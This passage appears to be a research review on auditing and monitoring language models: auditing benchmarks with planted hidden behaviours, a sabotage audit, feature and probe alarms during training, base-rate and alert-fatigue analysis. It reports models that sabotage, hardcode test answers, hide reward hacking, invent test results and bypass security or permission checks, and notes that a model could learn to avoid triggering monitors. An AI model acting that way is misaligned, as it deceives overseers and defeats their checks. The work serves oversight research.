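Both success rates may be somewhat inflated, because Anthropic used the same game to develop and test the agent. They are also weak evidence of how people would perform with the same tools, because the agent sometimes lost track of its findings during long investigations in ways that a person wouldn't.

Automating an audit can leave a person with more to read. A second Anthropic agent holds hundreds of test conversations with a model and looks for anything concerning. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but in doing so it produced many possibly concerning transcripts that a person had to review.

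### AuditBench

A single model with one hidden behaviour is a narrow test of an auditing tool. *AuditBench* has 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. There are four versions of each behaviour, which combine two ways of planting it (training on documents that describe it or on example conversations) with two ways of training the model not to disclose it.

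The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to submit ten predictions of the hidden behaviour. The run succeeds if another model judges any of the ten to be right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with every set of tools, or almost 900 runs per set. The scoring is generous, because a person who received the ten predictions would still have to work out which of them to believe.

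The SAE tool takes the 50 strongest features at each token of its 50 fixed prompts. At only 20 tokens per prompt, that would be 50,000 entries, far too many for the agent to use without filtering. The coherence filter drops every token position where the features score below 0.4 for fitting a common theme. The researchers chose this threshold after trying several on 12 of the models, where lower values let in too much noise and higher ones removed too much. The filter could still discard a single revealing feature if it appears among unrelated ones.

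| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only (default) | 35.5% |
| Chat and the same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

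The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. In text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, the target writes the user's message instead of the reply. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer. "Scaffolded" means a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once and the agent receives all the results. Without scaffolding, the three techniques did no better than chat alone.

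SAEs provided little benefit on any of the four types of model. The effect of interpretability tools in general depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On the easiest type, the five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. On the hardest type, nine of the 12 extra tools made the agent perform worse than it did with chat alone.

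SAEs did help with one behaviour. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On one version of this model, the default agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 runs, and the agent with SAE features did so in eight. The feature list included AI governance and criticism of government systems, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. In a single comparison, a gap this large would arise by luck less than 1% of the time. But the researchers picked this model as a case study from 56, any of which could have shown a large gap by luck. The content of the features is better evidence that the tool helped than the number of successes is. Three other tools did better on the same model, succeeding in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

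No interpretability tool helped the agent audit models that gave only positive feedback when the user was an Anthropic researcher, but not otherwise. Scaffolded user sampling, in which the target writes the user's side of a conversation, exposed this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The target produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated them. The SAE tool always returns features from the same 50 generic prompts, which probably never triggered the behaviour, and the agent can't choose other prompts even after it has a suspicion.

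### Why agents waste good evidence

*AuditBench* also tested each tool without the agent. The researchers ran the tool on a fixed set of inputs and asked a language model whether the output revealed the behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Agents often underuse their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. When agents could dictate the start of an answer, they often chose words that the target would probably have said anyway. In an earlier account of *AuditBench*, agents often called a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat. Scaffolding fixes much of this by generating varied inputs for the agent. Underuse is probably a smaller problem for the SAE tool, because one call returns all its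 output.

Noise is a more likely problem there. The agent has to decide which entries in a long list of SAE features matter without knowing what it is looking for. The clearest numbers on distraction come from Petri, whose summaries describe 50 test conversations with the target. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents that had chat alone. About half of the agents with summaries devoted their questions to ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the default agent almost never raised. With the summaries, agents identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. The summaries directed the agent to different behaviours without increasing the number it found.

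The third explanation is that an agent can see the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One set of models cheats on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The SAE tool returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the secret. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for hardcoded answers. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agents mistook this for sycophancy. Checking a hypothesis against evidence is much easier than coming up with one. People reading feature labels face the same problem, so reading more labels won't necessarily produce more findings.

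Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026, so current agents would presumably score higher. The researchers expect the difference between raw and scaffolded tools to narrow as agents improve. A stronger agent should use its tools and form hypotheses better, but it still would not see features that the filters had removed.

### Two hours with 2,100 transcripts

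The clearest case of an automated pipeline finding evidence and then losing it comes from an audit of transcripts rather than features. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to openly sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They also included two harmless versions. An automated agent tested the models with about 700 starting instructions and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

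The researcher classified all five correctly, with more than 97% confidence for the saboteurs. The researcher had two hours for 2,100 transcripts, less than four seconds each, and so could not read them all. The agent had given every transcript a summary and a set of scores, and the researcher read those with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. A score for unprompted bizarre behaviour was especially useful.

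The agent also wrote an overall report on each model and averaged the model's scores. The reports and averages exposed only the most blatant saboteur. For the other two, the reports left out clear examples of sabotage, including statements of intent, and the averages were no worse than those of the harmless models. The individual summaries and scores had almost always been right, but combining them obscured the evidence because all five models also behaved erratically in many other ways.

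The averages are easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose that each model has 2,100 transcripts scored from 1 to 10, that harmless models average 2, and that a saboteur does the same except for 1% of transcripts that score 9. The saboteur's average is

$$0.99 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 9 = 2.07$$

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.06, so a gap of 0.07 is indistinguishable from noise.

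Sorting the transcripts by score keeps the evidence visible. The saboteur has 21 transcripts that contain sabotage and score 9. Suppose another 42 score 9 for unrelated reasons. A person with 24 minutes for each model can read about five transcripts at five minutes each. If the person picks those five at random from the 63, there is about an 88% chance that at least one contains sabotage. The person will therefore usually find sabotage by reading 0.24% of the transcripts, as long as the individual scores are sound.

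This audit was easier than a real one might be because the sabotage was overt, it also appeared in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, and the researcher does the same job in Anthropic's real audits. But the background of erratic behaviour made the audit harder than usual. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have caught all three saboteurs by itself if the comparison had been with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaves much better.

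Subtle sabotage is much harder to catch, and having a person read the transcript may not be enough. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested people and nine AI auditors on transcripts of whole research projects and found that they struggled to identify what had gone wrong. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that auditors may need to compare a model's average performance on many tasks to catch sabotage that looks like honest mistakes, since no single transcript would be convincing. This can reveal a small, steady shortfall, although averaging hides rare blatant acts.

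### What pooling does to rare findings

Pooling raised the success rate of Anthropic's investigator from 13% to 42%, but it hid two of the three saboteurs. Whether pooling helps depends on how it treats a finding that appears in only a few runs or transcripts. The table shows this for ten independent runs. Each run has a 13% probability of making the rare finding, like the hidden objective in the July 2025 test, and a 60% probability of reporting the common one, an invented harmless oddity.

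| The pooled report keeps a finding if it appears in | Rare finding survives | Common oddity survives |
|---|---|---|
| at least one run | 75% | over 99.9% |
| at least two runs | 38% | 99.8% |
| at least three runs | 13% | 98.8% |
| a majority of runs | 0.06% | 63% |

Requiring three of ten runs to agree on a rare finding removes all the benefit of running ten, because the finding survives no more often than it would appear in a single run. A majority vote almost always discards it. Agents that write summaries don't apply an explicit rule like this, but a short report on thousands of transcripts tends to describe what is common.

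Keeping every finding also takes a lot of a person's time. If ten runs each end with ten predictions, as in *AuditBench*, a person has up to 100 to check, which would take over eight hours at five minutes each. Keeping only the findings that runs agree on saves this time, but it discards the ones that justified running the agent more than once. It is probably better to rank findings by how serious they would be if true, regardless of how often they appear, and to attach the original evidence to each. The researcher in the saboteur audit worked roughly this way.

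The same loss probably occurs in feature audits, though nobody seems to have measured it. An agent that summarises a thousand features has to leave most of them out, and a feature that fires only on a trigger is active in few of the texts the agent has seen. An auditor can check for this quickly by reading some of the most suspicious features alongside the agent's report. If the report mentions none of them, the absence of other problems from the report is only weak evidence that the model doesn't have them.

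### Planted and natural behaviours

All of these games measure how well auditors find behaviours that researchers planted, which are probably easier to see in a model's activations than natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, explain that narrow training often leaves traces that don't belong in the conversation. If a model was trained to keep a word secret, for example, an auditor can look for concepts that are active at the start of the reply but don't appear in the prompt.

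Natural behaviours often lack such traces. Karvonen and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The parameters were called "max" and "min", which suggested the wrong range. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 answers. Features for ranges and random numbers would look normal in that conversation, so an auditor searching for something out of place would find nothing. SAEs and two other tools that read activations did not improve predictions of the effect of such changes.

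Even among planted behaviours, ease of detection depends on the training method. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Results from four interpretability techniques still varied widely between training methods. The quirk was often harder to detect when the researchers had mixed it into the model's normal training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour would arise in practice. They also tried SAEs but found so little valid signal that they left them out of the main results. A high score in an auditing game may therefore depend as much on how the organisers built the model as on the tool.

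The same applies to methods that only use conversation. *How to train your model organism* (2026) gave an auditing agent models with planted gender or race bias. Without interpretability tools, the agent's success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often each model put its bias into words. A natural bias that the model never mentions would be much harder to find this way.

Games also fix the number of things to find. Every *AuditBench* model has one planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would flag a harmless model. The sandbagging and saboteur games include harmless models, but two or three of the five models in each set were harmful. The share of harmful models in real audits is unknown and presumably much lower, so the same error rate would produce many more false alarms for each true finding.

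This kind of scoring gives credit only for naming the planted behaviour, so an agent that notices any other fault gets none. Some of the first models made for *AuditBench* had such a fault. Because of a mistake in the training data, they sometimes failed to stop at the end of an answer and wrote the user's next message as well. The researchers discovered this in a separate check, when they had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for anything they had not planted. The fault was in about a fifth of them. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments.

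## Feature alarms, thresholds and alert fatigue

Auditors can also use a feature they trust as an alarm on new transcripts, so that a person reads only the ones it flags. The amount of reading then depends on where the team sets the threshold rather than on the size of the dictionary. But seriously bad behaviour is rare, so even a good alarm will mostly flag harmless transcripts.

### How a feature becomes an alarm

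The fullest public description of such a system is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only selected partners could use because of its hacking skills. The system monitored the model during post-training, the later part of training, when a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

The team chose a list of concepts in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). An automated pipeline used contrastive pairs to find SAE features for each concept, and the team added features that had stood out in earlier investigations of single transcripts. At intervals during training, the team sampled transcripts and calculated each feature's highest activation on each one. It flagged a transcript if this maximum was in the 99th percentile relative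 to a calibration set of reference transcripts.

Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The pipeline dropped clusters where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as when the model was reading about deception or writing a story with a liar in it. It filtered the remaining clusters for concerning behaviour. People reviewed only the ones that looked worst, so most flagged transcripts probably never reached a person.

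A threshold at the 99th percentile flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature, whether or not the model has done anything wrong. Using the maximum also makes long transcripts more likely to be flagged. Suppose 1% of 1,000-token transcripts pass the threshold by ordinary variation. A transcript ten times as long has roughly ten chances to pass it, so its probability of being flagged is roughly $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%. A team that calibrates on short chats and then monitors long coding sessions would get far more alarms than it planned for.

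Anthropic describes three flagged episodes. In the first, the model searched the file system for information on how the task would be scored, and found it. A feature for strategic manipulation was active during the search. In the second, the model couldn't finish a browser task with its tools, so it opened the computer's application finder and ran shell commands from there. Features for snooping and for bypassing security were active. In the third, because of a bug, the model had to delete files without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing was active while it considered this. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that training on it could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral ones.

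All three were worth reviewing, and the third also exposed a faulty training task. But they are selected examples, and Anthropic gives no counts of flags or false alarms, so outsiders can't calculate the system's precision. An active feature also doesn't establish what caused the behaviour. In a separate analysis of destructive actions by early versions of the model, Anthropic found that features for transgression made such actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, where they seemed to prompt caution or refusal.

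Anthropic fixed some of the training problems that the alarms revealed, but never used feature activations directly as a training signal. This was probably because a model rewarded for not triggering an alarm could learn to misbehave without activating the feature.

### What later system cards changed

Two later cards describe different arrangements: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September.

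| Card | What raised the alarm | Transcripts covered | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | SAE features | periodic samples from post-training | Claude clustered and filtered them, people read the worst clusters |
| June | trained probes | every transcript for most of post-training | the same, plus an AI investigator with interpretability tools |
| September | behavioural monitoring | those already flagged, mostly from an early snapshot | an AI investigator examined activations, Claude clustered its findings, people reviewed the clusters |

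The June system used probes instead of SAE features. Some of these probes caught problems outside their subject. A probe for boredom flagged a case of reward hacking in which the model found the finished solution in a project's history, used it, and did not mention this in its report. A probe for instruction violations flagged a transcript in which the user had asked for an exhaustive search and the model stopped after one search, with 2.43 million tokens left. A team that monitors only the obvious concepts would miss accidental finds like the reward hacking case, but each extra alarm brings false positives.

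The investigator in the June and September cards relied mainly on a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into short descriptions. Anthropic warns that these descriptions can be hallucinated and shouldn't be treated as reliable readouts of the model's thoughts. During triage, a vivid but wrong description could make a false alarm look convincing.

By September, the published analysis of internals started from transcripts that already looked bad. In one case, the model claimed a game-playing program had won in test runs that never took place, while descriptions of the model's activations mentioned invented results. Starting from suspicious behaviour greatly reduces the amount of reading, but this analysis would not have covered a model that behaved normally while representing something worrying. Detecting such models is the main reason to monitor activations.

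### The base-rate sum

Suppose that a team monitors 100,000 transcripts, of which 10 are bad. The feature is active above the threshold on 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the harmless ones. It then flags 9 bad transcripts and about 1,000 harmless ones, for a total of 1,009. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes 50 hours. In general, with a base rate $b$, a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $a$,

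$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,a}$$

which here is 0.9%. The team could not tell from the number of flags that anything was wrong, because chance alone would move the total by about 30 in either direction.

Neither assumption is especially pessimistic. The September card reports that monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety controls, or launching helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and the example assumes a base rate of exactly 0.01%. In one test in the April card, an AI monitor raised false alarms on about 2% of harmless runs.

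A second filter helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it keeps 90% of the bad transcripts and only 5% of the harmless ones, the team has 58 left to read, 8 of them bad, which takes three hours. But two filters can easily share a weakness. If both react to fiction about deception, the second might let through half of the false alarms, leaving 508 transcripts and 25 hours of work.

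Adding features increases the number of false alarms. If 20 features each flag 1% of harmless transcripts independently, then $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18.2%, of harmless transcripts set off at least one. The team could cut this share to 0.1% by requiring at least three of the 20 to be active. The last row of the table assumes that seven of the ten bad transcripts meet that requirement.

| Alarm | Bad transcripts flagged | False alarms | Precision | Hours of review |
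|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 50 |
| One feature and a good second filter | 8 | 50 | 14% | 3 |
| One feature and a filter with similar weaknesses | 8 | 500 | 1.6% | 25 |
| Any of 20 features | up to 10 | 18,200 | 0.05% | 910 |
| At least three of 20 features | 7 | 100 | 6.5% | 5 |

Real features are not independent. A spy story could activate features for deception, snooping and security bypass together, so the last row understates false alarms. A team could also keep the total false-alarm rate for 20 features at or below 1% by setting each threshold at the 99.95th percentile, but it would then miss weaker signals.

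Focusing on places where the behaviour is common can help even more. If 1% of transcripts were bad instead of 0.01%, the same single feature would have a precision of 48%. Some training tasks seem much riskier than others. In an analysis of a related model, Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each coding transcript and looked for signs that the model was thinking about how a grader would score it. Cases where the model seemed to exploit this occurred almost entirely in environments that Anthropic had already classed as high-risk. A team that monitors only these environments will miss whatever happens elsewhere.

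### What false alarms do to readers

The calculations so far assume that the reader recognises every bad transcript, but experience in other fields suggests otherwise. In security operations centres, analysts check automated warnings of possible cyberattacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines alert fatigue by three quantities: the share of harmless alerts that analysts call malicious, the share of alerts that nobody decides on, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. A centre has alert fatigue when at least one of these exceeds the level it can tolerate.

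Their survey cites one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At three minutes per alert, an analyst would work about 500 hours for each real one. Analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming by severity or relying too much on the tool's own scores, all of which an attacker can exploit. The remedies are less well documented than the problem, because only a few of the survey's 87 core studies have evidence from working centres.

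In 2022, Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 about false alarms. The 99% false positives in the paper's title reflects what practitioners reported and is not a measured rate. Many of the alarms they called false were what the researchers termed benign triggers, where the rule had correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity was legitimate in that organisation. A deception feature that activates on deception in a short story is a similar case. Retraining the feature won't remove this kind of alarm, because the feature is already detecting deception correctly. The reader or a later filter has to use the context to rule it out.

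Repetition seems to matter at least as much as volume. In 2017, Ancker and colleagues analysed how 112 primary care clinicians responded to automated reminders and drug warnings. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder in the same visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. They found no sign that clinicians lost interest in a newly introduced alert over time, or that workload alone had an effect. The study was observational, and clinicians may well be right to override repeated reminders, but repeats still look like the easiest alerts to cut.

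### Rare targets and trusted tools

People also miss rare targets more often than common ones. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Evans and colleagues found a similar effect in radiologists in 2013. They slipped known cancer cases into ordinary breast screening, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of them. When radiologists read the same cases in a set that was half cancers, they missed 12%.

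These rates change the comparison in the base-rate table. With one feature, 0.9% of the flagged transcripts are bad, close to the rarest condition in Wolfe's experiment. If the reader misses 30% of the bad transcripts, the team finds 6.3 of the 9. After the good second filter, the share rises to 14%, and with a miss rate of 16% the team finds 6.8 of the remaining 8.1. The filter discards nearly one bad transcript, yet the team finds slightly more in a small fraction of the time. The miss rates come from searching pictures, and nobody seems to have measured them for transcripts. They may be lower there, since people have more time to think. Fleck and Mitroff's 2007 follow-up to Wolfe's study found that many of the misses disappeared when people could correct their last response, which suggests that part of the problem was answering "no" too quickly.

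An alarm can also make people less careful about what it doesn't flag. In 1999, Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Those without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of the events that mattered. Those with a usually reliable aid responded correctly to only 59% of the same events when the aid missed them, although the gauges still showed them. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system even when other available evidence contradicts it.

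Reviewers can also make the opposite error of following wrong advice. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Few people have long experience with SAE features, so auditors are probably closer to the first group. They may too readily see manipulation in a transcript that comes with the label "strategic manipulation" and an AI-written explanation, or skip a cluster that Claude has called uninteresting.

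### Ranking alerts and letting AI agents sort them

A fixed threshold produces too many alerts for a small team and too few for a large one. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) suggest giving each security alert a risk score and having analysts review the highest-scoring alerts first until their time runs out. They tested five scoring rules on eight datasets. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

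| An alert gets a higher score if | Mean AUROC in the best time window | p-value against chance | Possible equivalent for features |
|---|---|---|---|
| different kinds of alert occur close together on one machine (variety) | 0.87 | 0.0039 | several suspicious features in one transcript |
| many alerts occur close together on one machine (accumulation) | 0.81 | 0.012 | one feature active many times in a short passage |
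| the rule that raised it has a high severity level | 0.72 | 0.016 | a feature for a more dangerous concept |
| it does not recur at regular intervals | 0.57 | 0.42 | none obvious |
| that kind of alert is rare | 0.48 | 0.63 | a feature that is seldom active |

A weighted combination of all five reached 0.92. For each dataset, Uetz and colleagues chose the weights using the other seven. In the dataset where true alerts were scarcest, 44 of 9,186 alerts were true. Analysts who read the top 10% of the combined ranking would have seen 43 of them, compared with about 29 if the alerts were ranked by severity alone. They would still have read about 21 alerts for each true one.

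Auditors often assume that unusual features deserve attention, but rarity did poorly on average. Its scores varied widely between datasets. In the four where at most 21% of alerts were true, rarity scored 0.76 on average with a one-day window. In the other four, where at least 31% were true, it scored 0.20, far worse than guessing. In one of these, the attack had caused 98% of the alerts, so attack alerts could hardly be rare. Rarity may do better in a feature audit, where bad transcripts should be a tiny minority. But eight datasets are too few to be sure, and rarity scored only 0.40 on one where 3% of alerts were true.

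Variety has the strongest support and is easy to try. In Anthropic's shell-command episode, two different features were active. But variety won't distinguish a real break-in from a story about one, so it supplements a filter for context and can't replace it. Uetz and colleagues also tested without human analysts, and they point out that people who distrust a ranking may keep checking the low-ranked alerts.

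Using AI agents to sort the alerts introduces other errors. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,247 security alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. The agents could search the surrounding records before dismissing an alert or passing it to a person. The researchers tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, and each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. When an agent's searches returned nothing, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, as if finding nothing showed that the alert was harmless.

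Asking an agent to review its own decisions increased the number of errors. One self-review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, while another corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on to a person. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the standard approaches.

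The benchmark is easier than these results suggest. Two detection rules account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a filter that passed on only the alerts from those two rules would have missed just 2.2% of the attack alerts. Nobody could have known this beforehand, but it means the 3.1% may not carry over to more varied attacks. Dismissals also matter beyond this benchmark. When Claude drops a cluster of flagged transcripts as uninteresting, the investigation of those transcripts ends, so a decision to drop a cluster deserves at least as much checking as a decision to keep one.

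### When triage works: breast screening

The best evidence that AI triage can save attention without missing cases comes from medicine. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening in which an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could also see the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

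AI triage reduced the number of readings by 44%. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, with about the same rate of false positives. In the final results, published in early 2026, 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group were diagnosed with cancer after a clear screening result and before the next round. That difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI triage was not inferior to standard screening. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

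The MASAI trial supports triage in which a person still reads every mammogram and the AI determines only which ones get a second reader. Feature alarms usually determine whether anyone reads a transcript at all, which is riskier. Cancer was also about 50 times as common in the trial as bad transcripts are in the base-rate example, and radiologists have a well-defined target. The closest equivalent in an audit would be for one person to read every flagged cluster and a second person to read the most suspicious ones. The trial doesn't show how safely auditors can ignore transcripts that were never flagged.

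### Choices for a feature audit

The threshold should depend on what a missed case would cost. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard rule from decision theory. If a false alarm costs $C_{FP}$ and a miss costs $C_{FN}$, it is worth reviewing an item when the probability that it is bad is at least

$$t^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

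If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a probability of 9.1%. They tested the formula only in simulations without human analysts, so it doesn't account for fatigue. In the base-rate example, a precision of 0.9% means 111 false alarms for each bad transcript, or about 5.6 hours of wasted review. By the threshold formula, a developer willing to spend a day to catch one case of sabotage during training should accept that. If any of 20 features can trigger the alarm, the wasted review rises to 91 hours per bad transcript, which is much harder to justify.

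These figures are averages, and transcripts just above the threshold are usually less likely to be bad than those at the top. To turn an activation of 12 into a probability, a team has to use labeled transcripts to estimate how often transcripts at that level are bad. Without that data, it is probably best to rank the flags and read down the list for a fixed number of hours.

Grouping duplicate alarms should save the most reading time for the least loss. A model repeats the same kinds of tasks during training, so one faulty task can set off the same alarm hundreds of times. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 false alarms come from ten faulty tasks. If the reader opens three transcripts for each of those tasks and all 200 of the other transcripts, the reading time falls from 50 hours to about 12. But the reader could miss a bad transcript in a group of harmless ones. If one transcript in a group of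 80 is bad, three random picks have only a 4% chance of including it. Grouping by what the model did as well as by task reduces this risk, and so does opening the most unusual transcript in each group.

The clearest evidence on timing comes from tools that check code for bugs. Engineers at Facebook reported in 2019 that when they ran such a tool overnight and gave developers a list of problems, the developers fixed almost none of them. When the same tool commented on new code during code review, developers fixed over 70% of the problems it reported. This was not a controlled experiment, but the difference is very large and the false-positive rate was the same. Developers already working on the code did not have to recall what it was for. An alarm about a faulty training task should likewise go to the person who maintains that task during the run, because the model keeps learning from the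 fault until someone fixes it.

Raising alarms immediately can also make them harder to rank well. Uetz and colleagues got their best scores by using alerts from both before and after the one being ranked, which means waiting for half the time window, or 30 minutes for a one-hour window. When they used only earlier alerts, the combined score fell from 0.92 to 0.75. Few training problems need an answer within minutes, so a daily batch sent to the right person is probably a sensible compromise.

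The case for rotating reviewers is less clear. Mackworth showed in the 1940s that people watching for rare signals began to miss more of them within about half an hour, and European airport rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images. In breast screening, however, a 2016 trial by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues with over a million women found no improvement in cancer detection when the second radiologist read some batches in reverse order so that the two readers would not tire on the same cases. Reading a transcript is more like reading a mammogram than watching a dial. Rotating a reviewer out also loses what they have learned about each feature's usual false alarms. Short sessions seem worthwhile, but changing reviewers often may not be.

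Rotation is more useful as a check on automation bias. A second reviewer can read a sample of the flagged and dismissed transcripts without seeing the feature's label, the AI's explanation or the first reviewer's verdict. A team can also mix in transcripts it knows to be bad, as airports do with artificial images of weapons. This raises the share of bad transcripts that reviewers see. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses afterwards.

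### Alarms that nobody can mark right or wrong

People in all the fields compared here find out, at least some of the time, whether an alarm was right. A developer can check whether a reported bug crashes the program. In breast screening, missed cancers often show up within two years, which let the MASAI researchers compare the two groups. Security teams find out about some attacks late, and Uetz and colleagues had datasets in which every alert was labelled. But an auditor who clears a transcript flagged by a deception feature will seldom learn whether the model was deceiving anyone, and one who confirms the alarm often has no better evidence than the transcript and another model's assessment of it.

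Several of the remedies depend on this missing information. A team needs it to turn activations into probabilities, choose weights for a combined ranking, notice when its reviewers are becoming less accurate, and decide which alarms to switch off. Google has reported removing a code check when developers mark more than about 10% of its warnings as not useful. A feature team could add a similar button for marking alarms as not useful, but it would record only what reviewers believe, and tired reviewers tend to believe that an alarm is false.

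It is also often unclear what makes an alarm correct. In the episode with the emptied files, the guilt feature may have correctly tracked how the model represented its action, but the action was a valid solution to a flawed task. One reviewer could call this a false alarm and another an important find. Before measuring precision, a team has to decide whether an alarm is correct when the feature's label fits, when the behaviour took place, or when someone ought to act on it.

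Alarms for reward hacking are easier to tune than alarms for hidden goals or awareness of being tested. Reward hacking often leaves evidence outside the model, such as a copied answer or a test that passes only because the model edited it, so a team can verify the alarms and adjust their thresholds. Alarms for hidden goals or test awareness have no such check, and they are also the ones that other methods are least able to replace. The model also changes during training, while the SAE and the calibration set may date from an earlier snapshot, so a threshold that worked one month may be wrong the next.

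## When to stop, and how to estimate what was missed

An audit may find nothing because the model has no serious problem, or because nobody read the features that would have revealed one. To tell these two cases apart, a reader of the audit needs to know how much the team left unread and how likely the team was to notice a problem. Lawyers who search company files and researchers who screen medical papers face the same question, and they have several ways to estimate what they missed.

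### Lawyers who found a fifth of the evidence

People who search a large collection can badly overestimate how much of it they have found. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) describes keyword searches of almost 40,000 documents by the defence team in a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into searches. Each search continued until the lawyer declared in writing that it was satisfactory, meaning that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. Across 40 requests, the searches found an average of 20%.

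Even that figure is a maximum, because Blair and Maron sampled only from the unretrieved documents that seemed most likely to be relevant and didn't count any relevant ones among the rest. For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so a random sample of everything would have had to be very large. The lawyers judged the sampled documents without knowing where they came from.

The lawyers had little reason to suspect that they were missing relevant documents, since 79% of the documents they received were relevant. They were good at recognising relevant documents, and their judgments hardly changed when they unknowingly reviewed the same ones again. But they couldn't predict the words that other people had used. Staff who might have been at fault for an accident called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". A device that the lawyers knew as "trap correction" appeared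 elsewhere as "wire warp", "Roman circle method" and "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours tracing these names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

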